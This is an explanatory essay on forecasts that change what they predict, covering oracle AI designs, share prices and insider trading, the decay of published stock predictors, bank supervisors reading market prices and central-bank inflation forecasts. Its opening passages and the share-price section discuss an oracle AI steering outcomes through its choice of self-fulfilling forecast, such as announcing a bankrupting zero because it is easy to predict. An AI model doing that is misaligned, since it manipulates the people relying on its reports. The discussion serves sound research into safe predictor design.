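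Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this kind of discretion to bring about outcomes it favours. Rubi and Johannes consider letting the oracle choose whichever self-consistent forecast is better for humanity. They object that someone would then have to specify what is better, and avoiding that was the point of building an oracle instead of an AI agent.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

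Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines completely. He first considers requiring only that the resulting chance of success lie somewhere in the announced set. This requirement is too weak because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also always passes, but the founder learns nothing from it.

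His actual requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears a set of figures may settle on some of them and act on those, and the answer should still be right if she does. Write f(C) for the chance of success after people act on the set C. Heitzig calls C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

C contains every chance that could result from people acting on some part of C, and nothing else. The oracle must report the smallest such set, which lies inside all the others. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that it exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the results of acting on its parts. Unlike the 1954 proof, this argument works even if people's reactions jump.

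The oracle can build the set step by step, starting with the empty set. The empty set stands for refusing to answer, which leads to a chance of 0.4, so 0.4 belongs in the set. Acting on 0.4 leads to 0.31, so 0.31 belongs too. Acting on 0.31 alone leads to 0.23. Acting on 0.31 and 0.4 together leads to 0.27, because Heitzig assumes that a spread of figures unsettles people and pulls the chance towards 0.4. When he ran the procedure on a computer, the set filled the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points above that, up to 0.40. It contained neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the procedure starts from a baseline below 0.8 and drifts downwards.

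This leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but its designers still choose between two versions. In Heitzig's variant, the range must also contain every single-number forecast that would come true, and for the founder it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. He calls the choice between versions "a real modelling decision". The advantage is that people make this choice in advance, by a rule that applies to every question.

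The rule also depends on the baseline of 0.4, which Heitzig rejected as an answer. The construction starts from that number, and he proves that every strongly self-consistent set contains it. He defines this baseline slightly differently, as the chance of success after the oracle refuses to answer. Investors who see an oracle refuse may draw conclusions they would not draw if they never knew anybody had asked.

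### From the baseline to the equilibrium

A set with holes in it is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may announce only intervals. He proves that, under two conditions, the answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. For the founder this would be the interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The conditions are:

- The chance of success varies continuously with a single announced figure and never falls when that figure rises.
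- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that the individual figures in the range would lead to.

Heitzig acknowledges that the founder's example violates the second condition, so the theorem does not cover it. By his formulas, announcing the range from 0.95 to 1 leads to a chance of about 0.927, although announcing any single figure in that range leads to at least 0.933. A direct calculation still gives 0.10 to 0.40, because announcing a range within those limits never leads to a chance outside them. Such checks are worthwhile because the paper is a preprint and Heitzig states that he produced the text with the help of an AI assistant.

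The interval settles the founder's decision only if her threshold lies outside it. If she needed a chance of 0.45, she would close the company however the investors took the news, and if she needed only 0.05, she would carry on. Her actual threshold of 0.35 lies inside the interval. Heitzig suggests that when an AI safety check gives a range, deferring the decision should be an option alongside going ahead and refusing. The founder could do the same by waiting to see whether her investors pay before she commits her £350,000. If she cannot wait and prefers to judge by the worst case, she should close the company.

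By Heitzig's formula, announcing the interval from 0.10 to 0.40 leads to a chance of about 0.22, well below the founder's threshold. The oracle uses this number to check the interval but does not announce it, because publishing it would change the outcome again. If the oracle told only the founder, and she kept it to herself, the number would stay correct and she would know to stop.

The wider range, from 0.10 to 0.90, is even less help in deciding whether to carry on. But unlike the baseline of 0.4, it shows that the company would have an excellent chance if everyone came to expect one. A founder who learns this may decide to spend her time persuading investors.

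### Announcements as interventions

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work between two parts of a system. The Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, a separate program, decides what to release. The Predictor has to treat a released answer as an intervention, which they write with the same "do" that Hoyer used for actions. For the founder, the quantity it estimates is

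P(success | what is known about the company, do(announce *q*)).

The "do" matters because an announcement can also be evidence about the company. Anyone who learns that a well-informed oracle has announced 0.9 will infer that the company is good. Under the "do", the Predictor must not draw that inference. When it supposes an announcement, it can change its probabilities for future events but not for past ones, so the announcement can affect its forecast only by influencing investors and staff. For each *q*, the Predictor's data and prior beliefs determine one probability, and it never has to choose between self-consistent forecasts.

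Events that follow the release of an answer do not affect the same round of training, but developers may later add them, as ordinary observations, to the data for a new round. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest teaching the Predictor how announcements affect events by setting up small artificial cases in which predictions change outcomes and including the results in its data. This would supply some of the missing observations of g, but investors may not react as people do in toy cases. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

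The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after taking account of the forecast's release. If several qualify, it chooses one using explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. If none do, it can release the one that comes closest. This keeps the choice that Heitzig wanted to remove, but moves it to the Scaffold, where people can inspect it.

The choice of criterion matters a great deal to the founder. Bengio and colleagues (2026) mention safety as one criterion, which favours announcing 0.9 if the company's failure counts as a harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the least certain forecast, it is 0.8, which a small error would upset. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a criterion without such built-in preferences. He concedes that it does not quite fit the design, because a Scaffold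 releases one output and his rule yields a set.

### A true forecast that does not help

A forecast that is true of the actual world can also mislead a decision-maker. In *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, Chris Leong discusses a puzzle from Joe Carlsmith. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 if they win and loses 2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox gains 2 or loses 1. Backing the Yankees therefore gains 0.7 on average, and backing the Red Sox loses 0.7. Before a gambler bets, an oracle tells him whether he will win his bet. If he is going to win, backing the Red Sox gains 2 instead of 1, and if he is going to lose, it loses 1 instead of 2. It seems that he should back the Red Sox whatever he hears, although that bet loses nine times out of ten.

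Leong answers that the oracle's statement has to be true only of the bet the gambler actually makes. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win and that the gambler will bet on them if it tells him he will win his bet. It can safely tell him so, and this implies nothing about how a bet on the Red Sox would have turned out. Vladimir Nesov suggested saying instead that a prediction has to hold only in the world where the oracle delivers it, and Leong adopted this wording. Nesov then warned that it is too loose, because the gambler can still consider either bet after hearing the prediction, and the prediction has to hold only for the one he would actually make.

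Several readers objected. One said that an oracle makes only true statements, so it must stay silent if every possible statement would prove false. Leong's post already includes such a case. Suppose the Yankees are going to win. If the gambler would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose", both statements would be false. Nesov raised a harder problem. The gambler does not know in advance which bet the prediction covers, so perhaps he has to assume that it covers every bet he considers, just as he assumes that he is free to make any of them. Leong was willing to consider this, but that assumption leads the gambler to back the Red Sox again.

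In another exchange, one reader wrote that a decision-maker needs information about each of her options, or information that does not depend on her decision, and that information only about the path she will take is no use. The discussion gave the example of someone deciding whether to fetch her coat before a taxi comes. "The taxi will arrive in one minute" gives her a good reason to fetch it, since the taxi will come whether or not she does, but "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi" doesn't help her decide.

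A self-consistent forecast of the actual world can be unhelpful to the founder. Suppose she closes the company whenever the forecast is 0.35 or lower, and the oracle takes this into account. A forecast of 0 then comes true because she closes the company when she reads it, and it would come true for any company she ran, however promising. It gives her no information about the company's chance if she carried on. The baseline of 0.4 is for a world she is not in, but it would have been higher if her company had a better product.

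## A share price, known to one trader or to everyone

The founder's forecast changed her company's prospects because investors and staff reacted to it. A share price forecast may change what people pay for the shares without changing the company's prospects. Suppose a share costs £100 today and would cost £110 in three months if nobody read the forecast. How a reader should use the £110 figure depends on who else reads it and on whether the share price affects the company's business.

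### One trader reads it

Suppose that a single trader reads the forecast and tells nobody. If she could buy any number of shares at £100, she would buy as many as she could afford, but large orders push up the price. Say that each share she orders raises the price by λ pounds, and that she pays the same price for the whole order. If she orders *x* shares, she pays 100 + λ*x* for each and ends up with shares worth £110, so her profit is

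(110 − 100 − λ*x*)*x* = 10*x* − λ*x*².

Ordering one more share changes the profit by about 10 − 2λ*x*, so she should stop when this change reaches zero, at *x* = 5/λ. She then pays £105 a share, gains £5 on each and makes 25/λ in total. If λ is a tenth of a penny, she buys 5,000 shares and makes £25,000. Buying 10,000 would raise the price to £110 and leave her with no profit.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, explains why an order moves the price at all. His model has one informed trader, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and market makers who take the other side of every trade. The market makers see only the total of all orders. A large total may mean that somebody knows good news, so they raise the price to what they now expect the share to be worth. In the simplest version of the model,

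λ = ½ × (standard deviation of the share's value) ÷ (standard deviation of the noise traders' orders).

With a standard deviation of £10 for the value and 5,000 shares for the random orders, λ is the tenth of a penny used above. Twice as much random trading would make her order harder to spot, halve λ, and double both her best order and her profit. Her profit comes from the noise traders, since the market makers break even on average. Without the forecast she would have no reason to trade, so the value of information to her is her average profit over all the forecasts she might have received, good and bad, which is also £25,000.

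Her order moves the price only halfway to £110. Kyle proves that half of the trader's private information enters the price if there is a single round of trading, and that all of it has entered by the end if trading is continuous. She can make more money if she has time. Kyle (2023) describes a trader who buys patiently in small amounts to reduce the effect on the price. If λ stayed the same and she paid £100 for her first share, slightly more for the next and so on up to £110, she would buy 10/λ shares and make a profit of 50/λ.

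All this assumes that her order does not affect the final price. Kyle's model also assumes this, because the share's value is fixed before anyone trades. The forecast is then true of the actual world as well as the erasure world, even though she has read it and acted on it. The finance director's forecasts went wrong because her purchases changed the price being forecast.

The assumption can fail when the trader sells. If she has to sell her *x* shares on the market after three months, and each share sold lowers the price by λ, she receives only 110 − λ*x* per share. Her best order falls to 2.5/λ and her profit to 12.5/λ.

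It can also fail because of how other people react. Suppose the share would reach £110 because another company is about to make a takeover bid, but that company will not bid if the price rises above £103 first. An order of 5/λ takes the price to £105 and prevents the bid. If the share then falls back to £100, she loses 25/λ, the same amount she had expected to gain. An order of 3/λ would have taken the price only to £103 and made her 21/λ. To choose the right order, she needs to know why the share would rise, and she can't learn that from the figure of £110.

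### Everyone reads it

Suppose *n* traders read the forecast, and each chooses the best order given what the others buy. Each then orders 10/((*n* + 1)λ) shares. The table keeps λ at a tenth of a penny, although market makers would adjust it if they knew how many informed traders there were.

| Readers | Price they pay | Profit for each | Profit for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £105.00 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
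| 2 | £106.67 | £11,111 | £22,222 |
| 4 | £108.00 | £4,000 | £16,000 |
| 9 | £109.00 | £1,000 | £9,000 |
| 99 | £109.90 | £10 | £990 |

If the source publishes the forecast and everyone believes it, the price jumps at once to slightly less than £110, without anyone having to buy. No owner will sell for £100 a share she expects to be worth £110, and buyers won't pay the full £110 because they want a normal return for holding it. A member of the public who reads the forecast therefore has no reason to rush to buy, because the price has already risen.

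The forecast may still prove right. Suppose the share would have risen because the company was going to report good sales in two months. Publication doesn't change the sales, so the share still stands at £110 after three months, though it reaches that price sooner. But because the price rises early, a forecast for next week would be wrong. If the share would have stood at £101 in a week had nobody read anything, a forecast of £101 would be about £9 too low after publication.

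Publishing the forecast also moves money from buyers to sellers. Someone who has to sell 100 shares this week receives £1,000 more than she would have otherwise, and the buyer pays £1,000 more. The sellers who would have lost money to the private trader no longer do. So the forecast still matters to people with shares to sell, even though it no longer helps anyone find a bargain.

The three-month figure is safe only if something other than the forecast determines the price by then. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts a rise in share prices. People buy, and prices rise. If the oracle had predicted a fall, that would have come true in the same way. This can happen over a day or a week, when little else is likely to contradict the oracle. Over three months the company reports its sales, and a share that had risen to £130 only because of the prediction would probably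 fall back. A forecast about a company that reports nothing for years could sustain itself for much longer.

### The company needs to raise money

Suppose the company has 1 million shares and needs £20 million this month for a new factory. If nobody reads the forecast, it sells 200,000 new shares at £100. After three months the company, including the factory, is worth £132 million, or £110 for each of its 1.2 million shares.

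Publication now changes the final price. If investors pay £110 for the new shares, the company has to sell only about 182,000 of them, and each share ends up worth about £111.69. Investors who work this out will pay more than £110. The price settles at £112, where the company sells about 179,000 new shares and every share ends up worth £112. The self-consistent forecast is therefore £2 above the forecast for the erasure world.

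If only the company's managers read the forecast of £110, they learn that the market is undervaluing the shares, so they should borrow the £20 million instead of selling shares at £100. After repaying the loan (ignoring interest), the company is worth £112 million, or £112 for each of its original shares. The forecast of £110 is then false because the managers acted on it. It still gains the existing shareholders £2 million, which buyers of 200,000 new shares at £100 would otherwise have gained at their expense.

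A pessimistic forecast can move the final price much further. In an example of Armstrong's, an oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the company with the factory could fail in the same way, it would have two self-consistent forecasts, £112 and zero. An oracle rewarded for accuracy might well announce zero, because the share price of a bankrupt company is easy to predict, while a forecast of £112 will usually be a few pounds out. An oracle trained by erasure would not be rewarded for announcing zero in this way, and would forecast £110.

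A forecast of zero is more likely to come true if it drives away customers as well as investors. If only the investors left, someone who doubted the oracle could buy the shares for almost nothing, put in £20 million for the factory and own a company worth £132 million. Customers are harder to replace. If they stop ordering because they expect the company to fail, there may be no business left to rescue. The danger is therefore greatest for companies that depend on other people's confidence from day to day, such as banks and firms whose products need years of servicing. A company with plenty of cash and loyal customers would probably survive, and the forecast would be wrong.

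Most share trading brings the company no money, because investors are buying from one another. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews how this trading can still change what companies do. Managers may learn something new from the share price, and their pay may depend on it. The review separates two kinds of price efficiency that economists had tended to treat as one. *Forecasting price efficiency* is how well the price predicts the company's value. *Revelatory price efficiency* is how well the price reveals information that people need for their decisions. A price can predict value well but reveal little that is useful for decisions, for instance when it reflects the prospects of a factory that the managers already understand better than anyone else.

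The managers therefore have reason to be careful after somebody publishes a forecast. If the price rises from £100 to £112 only because traders read the same forecast as the managers, the managers learn nothing new from the rise. They may still mistake it for independent approval from traders and build a second factory. Officials who respond to share prices can make a similar mistake.

### Ninety-seven published predictors

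The examples so far use invented numbers. To measure the effect of people reading a forecast in practice, we would ideally compare the same forecasts in months when people had read them and months when they had not. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, came close to this with 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. Each predictor is a fact about companies, such as how their shares have recently performed or whether they have issued new shares, that researchers had linked to later returns.

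For most predictors, they calculated what an investor would earn by buying the fifth of shares that it favours and selling short the fifth that it disfavours. (To sell short is to borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.) They compared three periods:

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Decline from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
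| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines differ slightly from those calculated from the averages because they come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns.

The middle period resembles an erasure world because researchers have already found the pattern, but most investors haven't read about it. It is also a better baseline than the original sample. Researchers publish patterns that looked strong in their data, and part of that strength is luck that later data will not repeat. The average return falls from 74 per cent of its original level in the middle period to 42 per cent in the last. By this measure, publication removes about two-fifths of the middle-period return.

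The resemblance is imperfect, partly because some investors read the work early. On average, a paper appeared online about a year before the journal did, and its authors may have presented it before that. Early readers' trades would already have reduced returns in the middle period. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 per cent fall in that period as the most that luck and similar biases can explain, and the further fall of 32 percentage points as the least that publication can explain. Their results were the same when they used the online date instead of the journal date.

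A more serious difference is that nobody chose the unread months at random. They always came first, and trading became cheaper over the same decades, which would have reduced returns even if nobody had read the journals. To deal with this, McLean and Pontiff compared published and not-yet-published predictors within the same month, and still found a 53 per cent decline after publication. This comparison removes changes that affect all predictors equally, but not a change that mainly affects those already in print. The sample also includes only predictors that journals eventually published, so none stayed unread.

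They also found signs that readers had acted. Trading volume rose in the shares that a predictor selected, and short selling rose in those with low predicted returns. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on shares that are costly or risky to trade, as one would expect where λ is large.

Prices adjusted more gradually than in the example of a forecast that everybody reads and believes. Returns stayed at roughly their pre-publication level for two years, then fell further in the third and fourth. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading much into single years, but the delay is plausible. Some investors read a paper years after it appears, and others need time to raise money for a new strategy. Their buying can even raise the predictor's returns for a time.

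### How much of the decline comes from publication

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, repeated the comparison with 207 predictors. Returns were again 26 per cent lower in the first three years after the original samples, and about 50 per cent lower after that. The early figure by itself is compatible with a bias of anywhere between 0 and 46 per cent. They estimate from the strength of the original statistical results that luck explains a decline of only about 12 per cent, which leaves about 38 percentage points as a real fall in what investors could expect to earn. Readers' trading is one possible cause of that fall. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) estimates that 72 predictors lost about half of their risk-adjusted performance, with larger losses for those published more recently.

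Cheaper trading may explain more of the fall than McLean and Pontiff allowed. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* summarises a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors, which studies 204 predictors and links 61 per cent of the decay to easier trading, especially after American exchanges began to quote prices in decimals instead of fractions. The paper gives publication a lesser role. These findings are associations and do not establish the cause. But if easier trading did cause most of the decay, much of the gap between unread and read predictors would have appeared even if nobody had read the papers.

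Evidence from other countries also suggests that a published forecast changes a price only if its readers can afford to trade on it. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep them from exploiting the patterns in some markets.

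The most recent figures are the bleakest for investors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, give the median monthly return on about 200 published predictors in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| | All shares | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

They name both publication and cheaper trading as causes, but they divide the data by calendar date, so their table cannot separate the two effects. The 7 basis points are before trading costs. They say a typical strategy of this kind replaces so many of its shares each month that even modest costs come to about 20 basis points. They also adjust for luck, which reduces what the best surviving predictor earns from 66 basis points a month to 6.

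Most of the remaining return is in very small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. The private trader's formula suggests why. When λ is large, even a perfect forecast earns little, so traders have little reason to close the gap between the price and the forecast, and the predictor stays accurate.

Investors also have difficulty deciding how much money to commit. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, find that published predictors still earn more on average than their exposure to the whole market would explain. But an investor who uses data from before publication to decide how much to put into each predictor earns an extra return close to zero. Those data date from when few people had read about the predictors, and she is investing after many have.

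Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, provide a rough test of what happens when an investor finds a predictor herself and keeps it secret, like the trader who alone knew about the £110. They had a computer form 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without using economic theory, and selected those that had predicted returns in the same years as the published studies. In later years the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original return and the computer's ratios kept 51 per cent. Most of the computer's ratios had not been in any journal, so publication may explain less of the decline than McLean and Pontiff's comparison suggests.

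These ratios are not a clean sample of unread forecasts either, because many of the strongest concern investment, share issues and other subjects that academics have also written about. People who traded on the published predictors may have reduced the returns on the unpublished ones. An investor should still expect a secret predictor to earn only about half of what it earned in old data, because other people may have read about a very similar one.

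## Bank supervisors who read market prices

An investor wants to know what a share will be worth, including the effect of anything officials do. A bank supervisor checks that banks are sound and intervenes at weak ones, so she needs to know what a bank would be worth if she did nothing.

Suppose a bank's share is worth *v* pounds without help. The supervisor wants to help banks with *v* below 50, and her help adds £20 to a share's value. If traders know *v* and expect her to help exactly those banks, a bank with *v* = 40 trades at £60, and so does a bank with *v* = 60. Both prices are accurate, because buyers get shares worth what they paid. But she cannot tell from a price of £60 which bank to help. Without any prospect of help, the first share would trade at £40 and the second at £60.

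Suppose helping a bank costs the public £10 a share, and prevents £30 of damage a share if the bank is weak and none if it is sound. The bank is equally likely to be weak or sound. If the supervisor knows nothing more, her best choice is to help, for an expected gain of £5 a share. The accurate price leaves her in the same position, so it is worth nothing to her. With the no-action price, she could help only if the bank is weak, which raises the expected gain to £10.

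A forecast of what would happen without the forecast might be no more useful to the supervisor than the accurate price, because her examiners might find the weak bank anyway. Traders would then expect her to help it, and shares in both banks would again cost £60.

### No price at which the circle stops

Now suppose she has no examiners and relies on the price, treating £50 or more as a sign of health. For the weak bank, this leads in a circle:

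1. Traders expect her to help, so the share costs £60.
2. She takes £60 as a sign of health and leaves the bank alone.
3. Traders realise that no help is coming, and the price falls to £40.
4. She takes £40 as a sign of trouble and prepares to help.
5. Traders expect the help and bid the price back up to £60.

If the share price is below £50, the supervisor helps the bank, and that help makes the share worth £60. The supervisor doesn't help if the price is £50 or more. The same is true of every bank with *v* from 30 up to 50.

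The supervisor could raise her threshold to £70. The weak bank would then get its help at a steady price of £60, but the sound bank would have no steady price. At £60 it would qualify for help, which would make its share worth £80, and at £80 it would no longer qualify. The higher threshold moves the problem to banks with *v* from 50 up to 70.

### What the supervisor's own information adds

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyse the problem in general. In their model, traders collectively know the bank's *fundamental*, its expected cash flow if nobody intervenes, which corresponds to *v*. The supervisor sees the price and also makes her own estimate of *v*, which can be wrong by up to κ in either direction. In equilibrium, the price has to allow for the chance that she helps, so in the example

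price = *v* + 20 × P(help | *v*),

and she has to make the best decision she can from the price and her estimate.

If her intervention lowers the share price, she needs no estimate. She might, for example, sell a weak bank's assets in a hurry to pay its depositors. If this takes £20 off the shares of every bank with *v* below 50, the weak bank trades at £20 and the sound one at £60. Banks with different values of *v* always trade at different prices, so she can work out *v* from the price alone.

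When intervention raises the price and the supervisor has no information of her own, no equilibrium exists. Suppose two banks with different values of *v* had the same price. She would have to treat them alike, even if she decided by tossing a coin, so their shares would be worth different amounts and could not have the same price. Every bank must therefore have its own price. But then she could work out *v* from the price and help exactly the banks with *v* below 50, which would give the banks with *v* = 40 and *v* = 60 the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would lose money.

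Her own estimate solves the problem if κ is less than £10, half of what her help adds. If κ is 8, her estimate falls between 32 and 48 for the weak bank and between 52 and 68 for the sound one. She knows from the price of £60 that *v* is either 40 or 60, and she can use her estimate to determine which. She still needs the price, because an estimate of 48 alone fits any *v* from 40 to 56. If κ is 12, an estimate of 50 fits both banks, and the method fails.

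If κ is only slightly below the limit, the supervisor may still misread the market. If she watches share prices and traders expect her sometimes to help banks slightly above the cutoff of 50, the share prices of those banks rise to match those of weak banks less than £20 below them in value. Her estimate cannot always separate banks that close together, so she does sometimes help a sound one, as traders expected. When she watches the price of a bank's debt instead, the corresponding error is too little help. The errors differ because shareholders keep whatever is left after the debts are paid, while lenders never receive more than they are owed.

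So market prices cannot replace bank examinations, even though the model assumes that traders know the bank perfectly. Better examiners also make the prices more useful. But perfect knowledge is a strong assumption. When traders and the supervisor both make errors about the bank, Bond and colleagues could establish results only for the two extreme cases. No equilibrium exists if the supervisor has no information, and one exists if both sides are well informed.

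There is some evidence that expected help affects the price of real banks' debt. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and co-authors, in which the debt of weaker American banks rose in price when examiners gave the banks an unexpectedly poor rating, apparently because investors expected the supervisor to correct the trouble. Bond and colleagues also cite studies finding that the price of a bank's debt is only weakly related to the bank's risk when government support is likely. A supervisor who relied on those prices would miss some of the banks in most danger.

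### Recovering the no-action price

The most complete remedy that Bond and colleagues examine is a prediction market, where people trade tickets that pay £1 if the supervisor intervenes and nothing otherwise. The price of a ticket shows how likely traders think her help is. She can then subtract the expected help from the share price:

*v* = share price − 20 × ticket price.

When shares trade at £60, *v* is 40 if the ticket price is £1 and 60 if it is zero. The supervisor can therefore calculate the no-action price from two actual prices. They prove that this works however poor her own estimate is. But she must know how much her help adds, and outsiders must be able to verify whether she has intervened, which is hard if she helps by privately pressuring the bank's managers.

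She could also watch the prices of shares and debt together, or publish her estimate before trading starts. Either measure rules out the mistaken outcomes that arise when κ is slightly below the limit, but neither restores an equilibrium when her estimate is too rough. Publishing may make the estimate rougher, because banks may give less access to an examiner who will reveal what she finds. In a later article, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government should limit its transparency in some respects.

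The supervisor can restore an equilibrium by promising to follow a fixed rule based on the price, but she then has to depart from her preferred policy. She might promise to help every bank with *v* below 40 and none above 61, with a probability that falls steadily from one to zero in between. The price then rises from £60 to £61 across that range, so each value of *v* has its own price and she can work out *v* exactly. But she has promised not to act on what she learns, so she will leave some banks below 50 without help and help some above 50. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule makes her depart from her preferred policy over a range at least as wide as the amount her help adds. In a real market, the rule would also fail if random trading moved the price by even a few pence, because the prices of banks that differ by £21 in *v* would differ by only £1.

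All these remedies assume that traders' information reaches the price. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that it may not, because a government that responds to prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. For example, a trader who discovers that a bank is weak gains nothing by selling its shares at £60 if the discovery will lead to government help that makes them worth £60.

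### Laboratory banks

Nobody can observe a real bank's *v*, so it is hard to check whether supervisors misread prices. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (2013), Davis, Korenok and Prescott set the value themselves and had students trade. They studied contingent capital, which is bank debt that turns into shares when a trigger is breached. It is meant to give a bank new capital in a crisis, when capital is hardest to raise (Cleveland Fed, *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds*, 2018). Conversion can raise or lower the value of existing shares, depending on the terms.

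The experiment had 34 sessions and 424 students. In each round, a computer drew a share value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Ten traders started with two shares each and traded for 110 seconds. The shares were worth the full value to six traders and 60 cents less to the other four, to give them a reason to trade. Each trader knew what a share was worth to them, but not which group they were in.

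Conversion was desirable if the full value was below $5, and it added $2 to each share in some rounds and took away $2 in others. These are the numbers of the two-bank example divided by ten. Davis and colleagues compared three ways of deciding:

- Under a fixed trigger, conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5.
- Under a regulator, three students saw the median price and each chose whether to convert. The computer then carried out one of the three choices at random. A correct choice earned $10 in laboratory money.
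- In the prediction-market version, traders first bought and sold tickets that paid $1 if conversion took place, and everyone saw the ticket price.

When conversion was impossible, prices were on average only 14 to 28 cents away from the value. When conversion added $2, people often made the wrong decision:

| Value before conversion | Fixed trigger | Regulator | Regulator with prediction market |
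|---|---|---|---|
| Below $3.00 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| $3.00–$4.39 | 17% | 15% | 3% |
| $4.40–$4.99 | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| $5.00–$5.59 | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| $5.60–$6.99 | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| $7.00 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the regulator's error rate minus the reductions that Davis and colleagues report for the prediction market.

Under the fixed trigger, banks worth slightly less than $5 fared worst. Conversion would have raised their share value to between $6.40 and $7, but a price that high would have prevented it. The median price stayed around $5, on average $1.63 below the value after conversion, and more than half of these banks did not get the conversion they needed. Regulators erred most often with banks worth slightly more than $5. A price of $5.30 could belong to a sound bank worth $5.30 or a weak one worth $3.30 plus the $2 expected from conversion, and regulators often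 converted the sound one.

The prediction market greatly reduced errors for values below $5, where tickets cost at least 77 cents on average, a correct indication that conversion was likely. For values between $5.00 and $5.59, the average ticket cost 52 cents. Traders did not know what the regulator would do, so the price gave her no guidance. In the proof, by contrast, traders can predict her decision perfectly.

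Some of these errors have a simpler cause than the way price and help depend on each other. A trader who valued a share at $4.80 could not tell whether its full value was $4.80 or $5.40, so near the $5 cutoff some traders did not know whether conversion was desirable. The theory predicts trouble for every value between $3 and $7 when the regulator has no prediction market, but error rates were much higher within 60 cents of $5 than further away. A real supervisor might mind those errors less, because a bank that barely misses the standard needs help almost as much as one that barely meets it.

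The results are a bigger problem for the theory in the rounds where conversion took away $2. A regulator should be able to work out the value from the price in those rounds, but regulators wrongly converted 45 per cent of banks worth between $5.00 and $5.59. Many seem to have applied a simple cutoff to the price without allowing for what traders expected. The fixed trigger did worse, wrongly converting 67 per cent of banks in that range. If traders expect a bank worth $5.50 to convert, they will pay only $3.50, and the low price triggers the conversion.

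A follow-up experiment, *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion* (2017), gave some regulators their own information about the bank. These regulators made fewer errors than the fixed trigger when conversion lowered the share value. The fixed trigger still produced fewer errors when conversion raised the share value, which is the case where Bond and colleagues' supervisor needs her own estimate.

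### Inflation forecasts that stay at 2 per cent

A central bank can face the same circular problem if it sets interest rates according to other people's forecasts of inflation. Suppose its target is 2 per cent, and a surge in spending will push inflation to 3 per cent unless the bank raises rates. Private forecasters who trust it to act will forecast 2 per cent. *China's Circularity Problem* (2013), a blog post on monetary policy, describes how the bank may then conclude that there is no threat. If it does nothing, inflation reaches 3 per cent. But if the forecasters expect the bank to do nothing and forecast 3 per cent, the bank raises rates and inflation is 2 per cent.

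In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied central banks that use private forecasts as a guide in this way. In their model, a policy of strictly keeping those forecasts on target is usually inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people forecast rationally. If a bank managed this, every private forecast would equal the 2 per cent target whatever was happening to spending, so the bank could not learn from the forecasts when to raise its rate. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to having many equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

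The bank can still learn from private forecasters by asking about something its response does not change. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, the 1997 paper allows the bank to put private forecasts of shocks, such as the surge in spending, into its own model. The surge plays the same role as *v* does for the supervisor. Woolsey objects that the paper's argument assumes everyone knows the true model of the economy, when nobody does, and proposes that the bank combine its own forecasts with private ones. Orphanides, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, gives this some support. Private forecasts of inflation add nothing to the economic data if people forecast rationally, but they help a central bank if people are still learning how the economy works.

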